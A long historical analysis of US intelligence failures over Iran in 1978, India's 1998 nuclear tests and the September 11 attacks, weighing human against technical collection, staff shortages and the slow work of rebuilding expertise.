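Most analysts assumed that the Shah would use force if the unrest became serious. Devlin and Jervis noticed that almost nothing could disprove this assumption until it was too late. When the Shah held back, analysts took his restraint as a sign that the unrest was not yet serious.

The reasoning resembles the Israeli mistake about the silent listening devices. Suppose the protests are still small. A ruler who is willing to crush a real revolt will probably hold back, and so will a ruler who could never bring himself to do it, so

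P(restraint | willing to use force) ≈ P(restraint | unwilling)

A ruler's restraint should therefore barely change an analyst's estimate of whether he is willing to use force. It becomes evidence that he is unwilling only when the protests are so large that a willing ruler would have used force, and by then there is little time left to warn anyone.

Devlin and Jervis recommended that analysts write down beforehand how much disorder they thought the Shah would tolerate. Officials had been forecasting a crackdown since December 1977, when the protests were much milder, and didn't notice that they kept raising the level of disorder they expected him to tolerate. A written prediction would have failed by the spring or summer of 1978, and somebody might have asked why. Writing it down would have taken almost no effort and required no new source in Iran.

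Washington also had some evidence about the Shah's character. In 1951 the embassy had described his indecisiveness as permanent, and in 1953 he fled abroad during the coup that the CIA had organised on his behalf. Devlin and Jervis cite the bloody suppression of protests in 1963 as a case of his using force. But Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, attributes it to his prime minister, who ordered the troops to fire while the Shah kept out of it. If Balzer is right, the Shah had already failed twice to act decisively in a crisis. In May 1978 the American ambassador, William Sullivan, found him tired, depressed and "almost listless". The CIA's analysts reported his moods from late August, but never examined what they meant for his willingness to use force.

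### The dates don't fit

If Turner's cut had blinded the CIA in Iran, the gaps should have appeared after people left. They were already there.

| Date | CIA staff | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | | Reporting on Khomeini and on religion almost stops |
| 1973 | Schlesinger's cuts begin | |
| November 1976 | | CIA committee reviews reporting from human sources |
| August 1977 | Turner announces his cut | |
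| 31 October 1977 | First notices | |
| January 1978 | | Riots in Qom |
| 1 March 1978 | Earliest date for departures | |
| August 1978 | | "Prerevolutionary" paper issued |
| 1 October 1978 | Earliest date for the second group to leave | |
| Early November 1978 | | Analysts conclude that the Shah might fall |

The November 1976 review, included in the Wilson Center's *The Carter Administration and the "Arc of Crisis"*, shows that the CIA knew about part of the problem a year before the notices went out. The reviewers called reporting on most topics very satisfactory. They wanted American officials in Iran to have the widest possible range of contacts, but conceded that meeting the Shah's opponents was politically difficult.

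The 1977 cut can't have created the CIA's ignorance about Iran, though it may have slowed the agency's recovery from it. Officers who expect to lose their jobs may work less well before they leave, and the directorate was losing people just when it needed to learn about Iran quickly. Nobody seems to have shown that either problem occurred in Tehran.

A broader version of the charge fits the dates better. Devlin and Jervis attribute the lack of information about ordinary Iranians partly to "decisions made in the 1970s", so the shrinkage after Vietnam could have contributed. But they say at the start that they took the information as they found it and did not analyse its quality or how anyone might have improved it. They did not compare collection with analysis or clear the collectors of blame, though critics sometimes cite their findings on analysis as if they had. They also made severe complaints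 about collection in passing.

More conventional human sources would have helped somewhat. An agent among Khomeini's followers might have revealed how well they were organised and whether a quiet week meant that the protests were fading or that nobody had planned any. Someone close to the Shah's doctors might have learned that he had cancer, which the Americans did not know. But the biggest unknown was how many people would risk their lives to remove the Shah, and even the opposition's leaders could only guess. Members of the National Front, a secular opposition group, were as surprised as anyone by the violence in the city of Tabriz in February 1978. To learn more, the embassy needed people who worked more like good journalists than spies and talked to shopkeepers, oil workers and students.

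### The missile-monitoring sites

The United States had a reason not to look too closely at Iran. Its Tacksman stations in the north of the country intercepted signals from Soviet missile tests, and Lim writes that keeping them mattered more to Washington than Iranian domestic politics. The stations could operate only with the Shah's consent, and he remembered well what the CIA had done in 1953. According to Byrne, Washington had for some time given in to his demand that American intelligence have no contact with his opponents.

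The best argument that technical collection harmed human intelligence in Iran may be that keeping collection equipment on Iranian soil gave the Shah leverage over the Americans who depended on it. They may have avoided asking questions that would annoy him. This argument has nothing to do with budgets, because a larger CIA station under the same restriction would still have talked mostly to courtiers.

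The argument still needs evidence that somebody refused a contact in order to protect the sites. Devlin and Jervis say that officials limited contacts because of "other important US interests in Iran", which could equally mean oil, arms sales or the Shah's value as a barrier to Soviet expansion. The United States would probably have deferred to the Shah considerably even without the sites, which it also lost after the revolution.

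### Would the White House have listened?

Balzer thinks people who look for an intelligence failure place too little blame on policymakers. In his view, the reporting had improved by September 1978, but the Carter administration, especially national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, never reconsidered its support for the Shah. A House subcommittee had reached a similar view in January 1979. One analyst told the subcommittee that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran", according to a news agency report reprinted in The Mossadegh Project's *Pointing the Finger* (2015).

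Indifference at the top would help explain why Iran had been such a low priority, but it is a less convincing explanation for September. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence November 1978*, daily publications that month reported that the Shah had apparently recovered his confidence, and the National Intelligence Daily generally stressed that he and his army could cope. A State Department draft at the end of the month questioned whether he could last another two years but judged him out of immediate danger. A president could read all of this and reasonably decide to wait. Sullivan's cable suggesting that the Shah might have to go did not arrive until 9 November.

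Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution as an intelligence failure*, checked the diplomatic cables more systematically, using computers to measure their volume and tone over time. Jervis was a co-author, more than forty years after his post-mortem. The study found that officials in Iran did report the protests but did not stress how serious they were until too late, while officials in Washington were distracted by other events. These findings put some of the blame on officials in both places and support Balzer only in part.

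In a follow-up study, *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) tested Wirtz's proposition, drawn from Betts, that accurate signals always precede a failure. They collected 45,385 cables about Iran from 1973 to February 1979 and discarded about 14,000 as duplicates or unreadable. A language model turned each remaining cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then looked for cables that stood out from others sent in the same 90 days, and for months in which the whole pattern shifted.

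Unusual cables did not cluster before the revolution. If anything, they were slightly more common in the first half of the period. Some shifts in the overall pattern appeared from late 1977, but they were not exceptional. Kern and colleagues conclude that analysts faced a steady flow of ambiguous reports rather than a surge of clear warnings.

This is some evidence against the belief that the answer was already in the files, but an unusual cable isn't necessarily a warning. For example, one cable that stood out in the Afghan half of the study was about dried apricots. Like the 1979 post-mortem, both computer studies are also limited to what diplomats wrote down. If the embassy never spoke to the people in the streets, no analysis of its cables can recover what they would have said.

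### Rebuilding under Casey

William Casey, who had run agents into Nazi Germany during the Second World War, became CIA director in January 1981. With President Reagan's support, he got more money and hired more people, including case officers. The cost of rebuilding human intelligence is hard to estimate even roughly, because the government did not officially publish a total for intelligence spending until 1997 and much of Casey's new money went to covert action, such as arming the Afghan resistance, rather than warning.

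The CIA also needed time to recover from the cuts. Even while cutting jobs, Turner had insisted on hiring young officers every year, with the CIA's needs in 1987 in mind. Casey could fill the training courses quickly, but he couldn't hire someone with ten years' experience of running agents in the Middle East if that person had already left. Money was even less useful in Iran, because case officers no longer had an embassy to work from. Militants had seized the American embassy in November 1979, and CIA officers were among the hostages.

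Expanding the directorate did not keep its sources safe either. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had joined long before Casey, began selling Moscow the names of the agency's Soviet agents, and at least ten of them were executed. The agency could replace staff by spending more, at least until Congress and the White House cut it again after the Cold War, but it could not replace those agents that way.

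## India's nuclear tests of 1998 and the shortage of people to read satellite images

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices underground at Pokhran, its test site in the Rajasthan desert. American satellites had been photographing the site, but the Americans still failed to foresee the tests. In Iran twenty years earlier, they had lacked information that no camera could have supplied. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, describes the morning of the Indian tests in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004). The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard the news from her deputy, who had heard it from CNN. When Talbott called the CIA for details, its deputy director learned of the tests from him.

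George Tenet, the CIA's director, gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report stayed secret, but he explained his conclusions at a press conference on 2 June. The transcript that the CIA (1998) released is the best account of them. When asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, he said "about equal".

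### The warning of 1995

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test again until 1998. Late in 1995, American satellites photographed new activity at Pokhran. Burr (2013) has published some of the analysts' emails about the pictures, in one of which an analyst called the situation "clear as mud". The analysts were tracking cables that would carry measurements from a bomb in its shaft. The cables seemed to change shape from day to day, and the analysts could not tell whether someone had moved them or the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

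The Clinton administration acted before it was sure. Its ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. Wisner refused to let go of his photographs, according to Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey*. The New York Times revealed the preparations on 15 December, Clinton telephoned Rao, and India did not test.

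Jeremiah thought this pressure had probably averted a test. Burr is more doubtful, writing that Rao had authorised preparations but was not going to go through with a test. In January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that it would be "vintage Rao" to let his scientists get ready and then withhold permission. If so, Washington gave its own pressure too much credit. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, suggests that the apparent success of 1995 may have helped convince analysts in 1998 that India would hold back again.

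The Americans also saw less of the site than they realized. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) reports that they noticed more activity in the spring of 1996 but missed the most important fact, that Indian scientists had placed at least one nuclear explosive in a shaft.

### What India changed

Jeremiah said that by 1998 the Indians had learned which signs the Americans valued and were avoiding them. Most of the details come from press reports, which Clark (2021) collected in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, so the general point is better supported than any single detail.

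| What might have revealed a test | What India reportedly did |
|---|---|
| Heavy equipment moving about | Worked at night and returned each machine to its old parking place by dawn |
| Open shafts | Covered them with camouflage netting |
| Cables | Hid them under sand and local plants |
| Scientists at the site | Dressed them in army fatigues and sent them in small groups under false names |
| Radio and telephone traffic | Used code words, such as "White House" for one shaft |

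Clark also reports that India faked preparations for a ballistic missile test on the opposite coast to draw the satellites away. Jeremiah said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to that story. The press reported that Tenet told lawmakers India had picked sandstorm season to block the satellites' view, but nobody seems to have produced the weather records that would confirm or refute this.

The claim that India worked around the satellites' timetable is easier to check, because hobbyists track spy satellites and publish their orbits. Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, calculated when five American satellites, three with cameras and two with radar, had passed over Pokhran in the days before the test. He found gaps of three to seven hours, usually two a day, when none of them could see the site. India tested during one of these gaps, nearly two hours after the last pass and about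 two and a half hours before the next.

This shows that India had plenty of time to work unseen, whatever the weather. It is weaker evidence that India timed the explosion to fit the gap, because the long gaps in Thomson's table make up about half the hours it covers. A test at a random moment would have had about an even chance of falling in one.

A country under surveillance only has to hide what the other side checks, and once it learns what that is, it will change those signs first. In 1995, seeing no cables or trucks was decent evidence that no test was near. By 1998 it was much weaker evidence, though the cameras were no worse. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that analysts should have expected India to hide its preparations. Two years earlier, the House Intelligence Committee's *IC21*, a study of the agencies' future, had warned that such hiding was increasing and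 that the satellites then planned would be more vulnerable to it.

Wisner may still have been right to show the photograph. Jeremiah accepted that the disclosures had probably hurt a little, but said intelligence has value only when someone uses it. He advised disclosing only part of what is known, then looking for other signs. Finding those signs takes people who understand how a nuclear test works well enough to think of ones the Indians had not yet hidden.

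### "Behave as we behave"

Jeremiah's "bottom line" was that intelligence officials and policymakers alike had assumed India's new government would "behave as we behave". American candidates often drop drastic promises once in office. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, meant to keep its manifesto promise to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons".

There was good evidence that the BJP was willing to test. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, authorised a test during his less than two weeks as prime minister in 1996, but called it off when his government was about to fall. When Wisner visited him that August, Vajpayee asked, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy reported that he and his party would favour a test. He returned to power on 19 March 1998 and, according to Fair, decided on 8 April to test.

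Analysts had reasons to expect restraint, however. Indian leaders had considered testing in 1982 or 1983 and in 1995, 1996 and 1997, and had always held back, so a prediction of "no test" had been right every time since 1974. After the election Vajpayee said there was "no time-frame" for using the nuclear option, as the Arms Control Association's *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* reported. His government told a visiting American envoy, Bill Richardson, that a long strategic review would come first. A CIA paper of 13 April, five days after the decision to test, suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

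Fair interviewed American officials in 1999 and found that most had thought India had too much to lose by testing. It would face sanctions and risk losing the prospect of more trade and a presidential visit. One official still could not work out "why in the hell they would jeopardize all of this". In her account, India's scientists and politicians believed that new treaties would soon make testing much harder, so the longer India waited, the more it stood to lose.

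Specialists at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, made a related mistake. They believed that Indian scientists were not the ones pressing for a test, because the scientists knew how inadequate their country's capability was and a test might fail embarrassingly. According to Fair, the scientists had lobbied one government after another for permission to test, precisely because the 1974 device had been inadequate.

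Changing the number of satellites would not have corrected any of this. Jeremiah said he had talked to several other nations, which he didn't name, and that none had seen the test coming. This is some evidence that the mistake was not limited to an agency with a lot of collection technology. He recommended bringing in outside experts, and people to argue the contrary view, whenever a country went through a change like the BJP's election. He added that CIA analysts would say they had done exactly that and had still reached the same answer they had been giving for a decade.

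### The cutting room floor

Jeremiah found that the agencies could collect more images than they had skilled people to read. One analyst was regularly assigned to the Indian task. Jeremiah said there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor" that nobody had seen by the end of the day. He wanted more training for analysts and better tools for getting through the material.

In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a study for Congress, Best (1998) attributes the imbalance to how agencies get money. He writes that it is "perversely easier" to justify an expensive system that produces vast quantities of data than to justify more people to examine it. Schlesinger had found something similar in 1971. A budget committee can point to a new satellite, but an extra image reader will mostly report, correctly, that nothing has changed. Readers also suffered from the general decline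 in money and staff after the Cold War. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee attributed some of the trouble to that decline in *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998).

The effect on warning is easiest to see as a product. For a photograph to lead to a warning, four things must happen in turn:

P(warning) = P(photographed) × P(read in time) × P(recognised) × P(believed)

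Suppose, with invented numbers, that these four probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of a warning is then 9 percent. Perfect satellite coverage would raise it only to 10 percent, while enough readers to examine every picture promptly would double it to 18 percent. An agency in this position that keeps buying satellites is improving the part that already works. But the last two probabilities depend largely on what people expect, and both were probably low in 1998.

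The best evidence that delays in reading satellite images mattered comes from the final night. According to CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, which relayed a Washington Post report, a satellite recorded clear signs of a coming test at about midnight in Washington, six hours before the explosions. The analysts responsible were at home and saw the pictures only when they came to work, after India had tested. Thomson's table fits this account well, since it lists a camera satellite crossing Pokhran just after midnight Washington time and five more satellite passes before the explosions.

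A night shift might therefore have given Clinton a few hours to telephone Vajpayee, but it would not have given him weeks, because interpreters had apparently looked at the earlier pictures and thought they were routine.

Jeremiah's hindsight exercise should be interpreted with similar care. He put ten analysts and three support staff on the problem for about five days, and they could "begin to piece together" signs that something might be going on. The one person regularly assigned would have needed about ten working weeks to put in the analysts' hours. The team also knew that a test had taken place and when. Even so, Jeremiah stressed that the site had been busy on and off for years, and that the difficulty was judging whether the last few days were unusual.

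The gap between collecting images and reading them existed well before 1998. The Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) reviewed the failure to foresee India's first test and found that analysts had specifically requested satellite photographs, but nobody had then asked the interpreters to examine them. India was a low priority, and each office apparently assumed that another was responsible, so a shortage of interpreters doesn't explain the lapse. Officials recommended a fix within months, but Richelson finds the official explanations for 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar".

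Expectations also affected how the image analysts were deployed. The Independent reported that they were not on alert because India had persuaded Washington that it planned no test. In Israel in 1973, leaders had trusted a collection system that gave no warning and discounted warnings from people. In Washington, reassurance from people made officials less attentive to satellite images, and routine-looking images then made the reassurance easier to believe.

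### Would spies have done better?

Critics of technical collection like to quote Jeremiah's description of American human intelligence as "seriously limited". He was answering a question about India, but he said he was speaking "across the board without being specific to India", and he attributed the limits to agencies now having to cover almost the whole world. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) was blunter, relaying a New York Times report that the CIA had recruited nobody with information on India's nuclear intentions, and that India had recently expelled a CIA officer for a botched attempt to recruit its head of counter-intelligence.

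A source who knew of the decision to test would have been hard to find. Clark writes that even senior cabinet ministers did not know of it. Jeremiah had evidence that some Indian leaders did not know, though the officials Fair interviewed thought the government had deliberately misled them. A spy in the foreign ministry might have passed on the story of the strategic review, believing it was true.

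More people must have known about the work at Pokhran, including the scientists and whoever dug and guarded the shafts. But a spy among them could have raised a false alarm in 1996, when the scientists had a bomb in the ground and Vajpayee changed his mind about testing. Pakistan did give a warning. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan told ABC (1998) that Pakistan's prime minister had written to Clinton on 3 April to warn that India was going to test. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about Pakistani warnings, he said they had been coming "since about 1974".

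More people reading the images would probably have given hours of extra warning, and a very well-placed spy perhaps weeks. The easiest improvement would have been to take the BJP's manifesto seriously in March and watch Pokhran more closely. Jeremiah and Best both thought the agencies should have directed more collection at the site once the BJP took office, which counts against the view that they relied too much on satellites. In this case, they needed more pictures of Pokhran as well as more people to examine them.

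Asked whether good intelligence could have averted the tests, Jeremiah said, "Personal opinion, no." Many of Fair's interviewees agreed that the United States had too little influence over India. She argues that a warning would still have been useful for preparing a response that might have reassured Pakistan and kept it from testing too. Pakistan carried out its own tests on 28 May. American officials had run many exercises on how a war between India and Pakistan might escalate, but her interviewees knew of none on what to do if India tested.

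## Staff cuts in the 1990s, the September 11 attacks and the cost of rebuilding

The shortage of image readers in 1998 was part of a much wider decline. After the Cold War ended, American intelligence agencies lost money and staff for most of the 1990s. On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist organisation, hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. The agencies had been expecting al-Qaeda to attack that summer, probably abroad, but did not know when, where or how. The official inquiries found severe shortages of well-placed spies, linguists and analysts, but much less evidence that spending on machines had caused them.

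### The whole system shrank

The best-known figure for the cuts comes from the CIA's *Written Statement for the Record of the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004), in which George Tenet, who became director in July 1997, said the agencies had lost close to 25 percent of their people and billions of dollars of capital investment. When he took over, the system for recruiting and training case officers was "in disarray" and the agencies were not hiring new analysts.

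The CIA's presence abroad shrank even more. The head of its Directorate of Operations said the directorate had cut its overseas staff by almost a third, according to the Senate and House intelligence committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002). The directorate also closed stations in places it considered less important, including some where al-Qaeda was active. In 1977, by contrast, Turner had promised to protect overseas staff.

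The NSA depends heavily on technology, but its budget and workforce shrank for much of the 1990s, which suggests that the government was not moving money from people to machines. Managers cut a little from every activity until all of the agency's collection suffered. The agency had built its methods around the Soviet Union and was slow to adapt to newer communications. Michael Hayden, its director from 1999, wanted to move about $200 million into collecting modern signals, but other agencies did not want to lose the coverage they already had. In 2002 the NSA's language analysts still did most of their work with pencil and paper, and many kept their own databases on index cards.

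General shrinkage can produce the same symptoms as a shift towards machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's linguists can get through 40 percent of what it intercepts. If a quarter of the linguists leave while the volume of intercepts doubles, the share they can read falls to

0.40 × 0.75 / 2 = 0.15

The agency now leaves 85 percent of its intercepts unread, although nobody took money from linguists to pay for equipment.

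Even before the cuts of the 1990s, intelligence agencies spent most of their budgets on collection and operations and little on analysis, as 9/11 Commission staff pointed out at the commission's *Tenth Public Hearing* (2004). The cuts reduced an already small group of analysts.

Counterterrorism was an exception to the decline, and spending on it at least doubled at most agencies during the decade. The number of CIA staff working on al-Qaeda almost doubled between August 1998, when the group bombed two American embassies in East Africa, and September 2001. The cuts therefore did most of their damage indirectly, by weakening the overseas stations, communications and training that the people watching bin Laden relied on.

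### Sources near al-Qaeda, but none at the top

Before the attacks the CIA had no source in al-Qaeda's leadership, and no one gave it information precise enough to act on against bin Laden. It did have lower-level sources. Tenet said that by 2001 the agency had more than 70 sources and sub-sources on terrorism, 25 of them operating inside Afghanistan, and that the total had grown by over half in two years.

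The leadership would have been hard to penetrate no matter how many staff the agencies had. Bin Laden's closest associates were relatives or old comrades from the wars, and they shared their major plans with few people. Many lived in Afghanistan, where the United States had no embassy. The main way into the south of the country was through Pakistan, whose relations with Washington had worsened after its nuclear tests in 1998.

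The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) partly blames the lack of American-recruited sources on "excessive reliance on foreign liaison services", meaning the intelligence agencies of other countries. This matters for the argument about machines because the CIA had handed much of its recruiting to foreign case officers, who had the languages and the local knowledge, rather than to satellites. In some countries this worked very well. For example, an arrest in July 2001 allowed the CIA and its partners to stop a plot to bomb an American embassy in Europe. In others the CIA learned very little, and several European governments did not think al-Qaeda was much of a threat.

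The agencies also made poor use of one of their best sources. Many of the people who told the CIA about terrorism were volunteers who walked into an embassy. Only about one in ten had valuable information, so checking them took a lot of time. Jamal al-Fadl, who began talking to the Americans in 1996, was one of those who did. At about that time the agencies learned that bin Laden had his own organisation, with its own commanders and targets, and had been involved in attacks on American troops. Yet in 1997 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center still described bin Laden as a financier of terrorism. That year's update of the national estimate on terrorism left out the new information, and the Commission's staff found no document from before 1999 that described al-Qaeda as an organisation.

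Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, told the 9/11 Commission that this criticism was too harsh. The 1997 update had reported that bin Laden's associates were watching institutions in the United States and concluded that an attack there was becoming more likely. Tenet added that officials received such information in many other forms. Even so, an analyst who wanted to understand what al-Qaeda was would have found no authoritative account, although a human source had supplied much of the material for one.

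### Five analysts

The two committees had trouble counting the people who had been working on al-Qaeda because the agencies kept poor records of who worked on what.

| Staff before the attacks | Number |
|---|---|
| Counterterrorist Center analysts working full-time on al-Qaeda, 1998–2000 | 3 |
| The same, 2000 to September 2001 | 5 |
| All CIA analysts giving al-Qaeda at least part of their attention | fewer than 40 |
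| FBI analysts supporting al-Qaeda cases | fewer than 10 |
| FBI analysts studying al-Qaeda's wider strategy | 1 |
| FBI agents with the Arabic needed to recruit sources | 21 |

The CIA gave higher figures for 1999, with nine analysts at the center and eight elsewhere assigned to al-Qaeda. Either way, few people had time to think about anything beyond the latest threat. One analyst at the center had written a long, comprehensive paper on bin Laden's organisation by 1998. Her supervisor thought it unpublishable and divided the subject into four papers for four other analysts. Two of those took more than two years to appear, and nobody finished the other two until after the attacks. In July 2001 the center created a branch of about ten analysts for this kind of long-term work, but its chief did not start until 10 September.

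The analysts at the center were also inexperienced, averaging three years in the job, compared with eight in the CIA's main analytical branch. At the FBI, an internal study in January 2002 judged 66 percent of its 1,200 intelligence research specialists unqualified. The bureau had tried to improve matters in 1996 by hiring about fifty analysts, many with advanced degrees, but most left within two years because they were unhappy with their assignments.

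Money was only part of the reason. Staff at both agencies also thought operations mattered more than analysis. A manager at the Counterterrorist Center told the Senate and House intelligence committees that case officers disliked taking direction from "the ladies from the Directorate of Intelligence". In late 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration offered the center help from its nearly two dozen analysts in return for more access to information. The center refused because it wanted to protect its sources, and it reportedly turned down a similar offer from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In this case analysts ranked below the officers who recruited spies, and their low status had little to do with technical collection.

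The lack of analysis weakened efforts to avoid surprise attacks. Analysts watching the Soviet Union had developed a method for this over several decades. They imagined how an enemy might attack, worked out what signs would come first, asked collectors to look for those signs, and arranged defences. The Commission's staff found that the Counterterrorist Center had not applied this method to attacks using aircraft, although several reports since 1994 had mentioned terrorists using planes as weapons.

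Anyone who had applied it would soon have noticed that the attackers needed a pilot willing to die, so an obvious sign to look for was a suspected extremist learning to fly large jets. Such signs appeared twice that summer. On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix warned his headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had seemed suspicious. The CIA briefed Tenet on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the briefing had no evident effect on warning.

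This looks easier in hindsight than it was. Aircraft appeared in only a few of thousands of threat reports, and analysts would have had to repeat the exercise for boats, trucks and other weapons. But the exercise needed no new source or satellite, and a few analysts could probably have covered the most likely methods in several months.

### The intercepts nobody had translated

Shortages of linguists had more direct effects. The FBI had not reviewed or translated 35 percent of the Arabic material that it collected under court orders for intelligence surveillance. The inquiry's most quoted figure on languages is that the agencies were only 30 percent ready in the languages most important for counterterrorism. It comes from the NSA, which measured the share of the work done by qualified language analysts. But it dates from 2002 and was low partly because, after the attacks, the NSA had moved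 linguists from subjects they knew well to terrorism, which they had to learn.

Between 8 and 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted messages suggesting that terrorists might be about to act, but it translated them only after the attacks. Press reports quoted one as saying "tomorrow is zero hour". The Commission's staff reported later information suggesting that the messages concerned an offensive by al-Qaeda and the Taliban, Afghanistan's rulers, against their Afghan opponents. Washington would have learned from a prompt translation that something was about to happen, but probably in Afghanistan rather than the United States. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of the harm done by having too few linguists.

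Hayden told the committees that the shortage was general. If war had broken out in Korea, or something unexpected had happened in the Taiwan Strait, he said, he would instead have been explaining why he had too few analysts and linguists on that problem. An inquiry into either event would therefore have found a shortage, whether or not it was the cause.

### Two hijackers the CIA knew about

The most serious lapse concerned information the agencies already had. In January 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon, attended a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. The CIA knew about the meeting, and by late 2000 it also knew that al-Mihdhar had a multiple-entry US visa and that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Until August 2001, it did not put either man on a watchlist or tell the FBI that they might be in the country. The Joint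 Inquiry found that important parts of the information went unused for as long as eighteen months. One CIA officer told investigators that the trip to Los Angeles had not seemed important because he was interested only in the men's connection to Yemen.

The NSA had information about al-Mihdhar too. Early in 2000 it analysed several communications between him and a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but nobody realised he was in the United States at the time. The NSA considered people inside the country the FBI's responsibility and avoided targeting them, partly because Congress had investigated its domestic spying in the 1970s. The two agencies had no plan for deciding who would cover calls between the United States and abroad, a problem that neither better equipment nor more case officers would have solved.

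In 2000 both men had numerous contacts with a long-standing FBI counterterrorism informant in San Diego, who later denied any advance knowledge of the plot. The informant's handler had not heard about the CIA's information, so he had no reason to ask about them. When the FBI began searching for the two men in August 2001, nobody asked its informants where they were. The handler later insisted that he could have found them through his sources.

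Overwork may have contributed. The CIA staff responsible for al-Qaeda worked extremely long hours without relief, and tired people are more likely to forget to send a message. But sending the names to the FBI would have taken very little time, and a larger staff could easily have made the same mistake. The agencies also had too little technology for sharing information. Tenet blamed fragmented systems, which included at least four separate databases of terrorists' identities and dozens of watchlists, many of them badly maintained. The FBI's computers made things worse, because they gave the Phoenix agent no reliable way to find out whether other offices had noticed extremists at flight schools. The agents holding Moussaoui did not know about the Phoenix agent's warning.

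Nobody knows whether passing on the names would have stopped the attacks. The committees thought it might have let the government keep some hijackers out of the country, detain them or watch them. Sharing the names would probably have had a better chance of preventing the attacks than an extra spy in Afghanistan, because few people in al-Qaeda knew the plan.

### What rebuilding took

Tenet made rebuilding the CIA his highest priority when he became director. In April 2004, almost seven years later, he told the 9/11 Commission that it would take "another five years" to have the clandestine service the country needed. By his estimate, rebuilding would take nearly twelve years, until about 2009. The budget cuts had lasted about six years, from 1990 to 1996, and budgets then stayed flat for roughly four more.

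His estimate that recovery needed five more years fits what the committees heard from people with less at stake, though he had reasons to make the job sound long. In the same CIA statement, he was defending his record and asking for steady funding. A long estimate also made it harder to blame him for failures in the meantime.

Part of the delay came from how Congress and the White House supplied the money. Much of the CIA's spending on al-Qaeda came from supplemental appropriations, extra sums granted in response to events such as the embassy bombings. These can pay for an operation, but managers are reluctant to hire career staff when they don't know whether the money will come again next year. The FBI's director asked for 1,895 more agents, analysts, linguists and others for counterterrorism over three years and received 76. At the CIA, the unit tracking bin Laden told Tenet in early 2001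 that it needed people, not money.

The Commission's staff also criticised Tenet for trying to rebuild every part of the CIA at once, which they said risked giving the most urgent work only an average share of the new money. Tenet and his head of operations replied that counterterrorism depended on the whole agency, and Tenet called the charge that he had no plan for the war on terrorism "flat wrong". Both arguments have some merit. Five full-time analysts was a very small number for an enemy on whom Tenet had declared war in 1998, but case officers chasing al-Qaeda needed the stations and language schools that earlier cuts had weakened.

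After the attacks, money was no longer the main constraint. In November 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the CIA to increase by half its numbers of operations officers, analysts and speakers of the most important languages. The government's published total for intelligence spending was $26.6 billion in 1997. In 2007 the national programme alone, which leaves out much of military intelligence, cost $43.5 billion. Neither figure shows the cost of replacing lost expertise. Agencies budgeted for items such as satellites and officers rather than for missions, and the committees found that the agencies could not readily say how much they had spent on counterterrorism, let alone on rebuilding.

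Rapid hiring has a cost that doesn't appear in budgets. Suppose a service has 1,000 officers and 5 percent leave each year. If it only replaces them, then after five years about 23 percent of its officers have less than five years' experience. If it also grows by half in that time, the share is

1 − 0.95⁵ / 1.5 ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of the service's officers are now fairly new. Before the expansion, the service had more than three experienced officers for each newcomer, and now it has about one. Those experienced officers have to train and supervise the recruits, but they are also the people the service most needs in the field.

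Training is slow. A new case officer spends more than a year in training before a first posting abroad. The State Department's language school allows 88 weeks of full-time study to reach a professional level in Arabic, and even that may not be enough. The director of the CIA's language school told the committees that an officer needs far better Arabic to debrief a volunteer thoroughly than to chat at a party or even to recruit someone. NSA linguists needed to know even more, because the people they listened to spoke all the major dialects and constantly referred to Islamic ideas that few of the linguists had studied. The CIA had also rewarded generalists since the mid-1970s, so an officer who spent years on one language and region could fall behind colleagues who moved around.

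Then the officer has to find someone worth recruiting, win that person's trust, and wait for them to rise to a position with access to secrets. An agency can't speed this up by paying more. Like Casey in the 1980s, Tenet could quickly hire new officers but not officers with ten years' experience.

Some of the CIA's capabilities did recover quickly. Almost half of its sources and programmes in Afghanistan on the day of the attacks were less than eighteen months old, and Tenet said they helped the military campaign that began there that October. The agency could apparently recruit people on the edges of a target within a year or two of making it a priority, but it still had nobody near bin Laden.

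### Ratcliffe's complaint in 2025

The clandestine service should have recovered by about 2009, according to Tenet's timetable. But on 15 January 2025 John Ratcliffe, Donald Trump's choice to run the CIA, told senators that on human intelligence "we are not where we are supposed to be" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Nomination of John L. Ratcliffe*, 2025). The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, had just accused the agency of neglecting its main job of stealing secrets.

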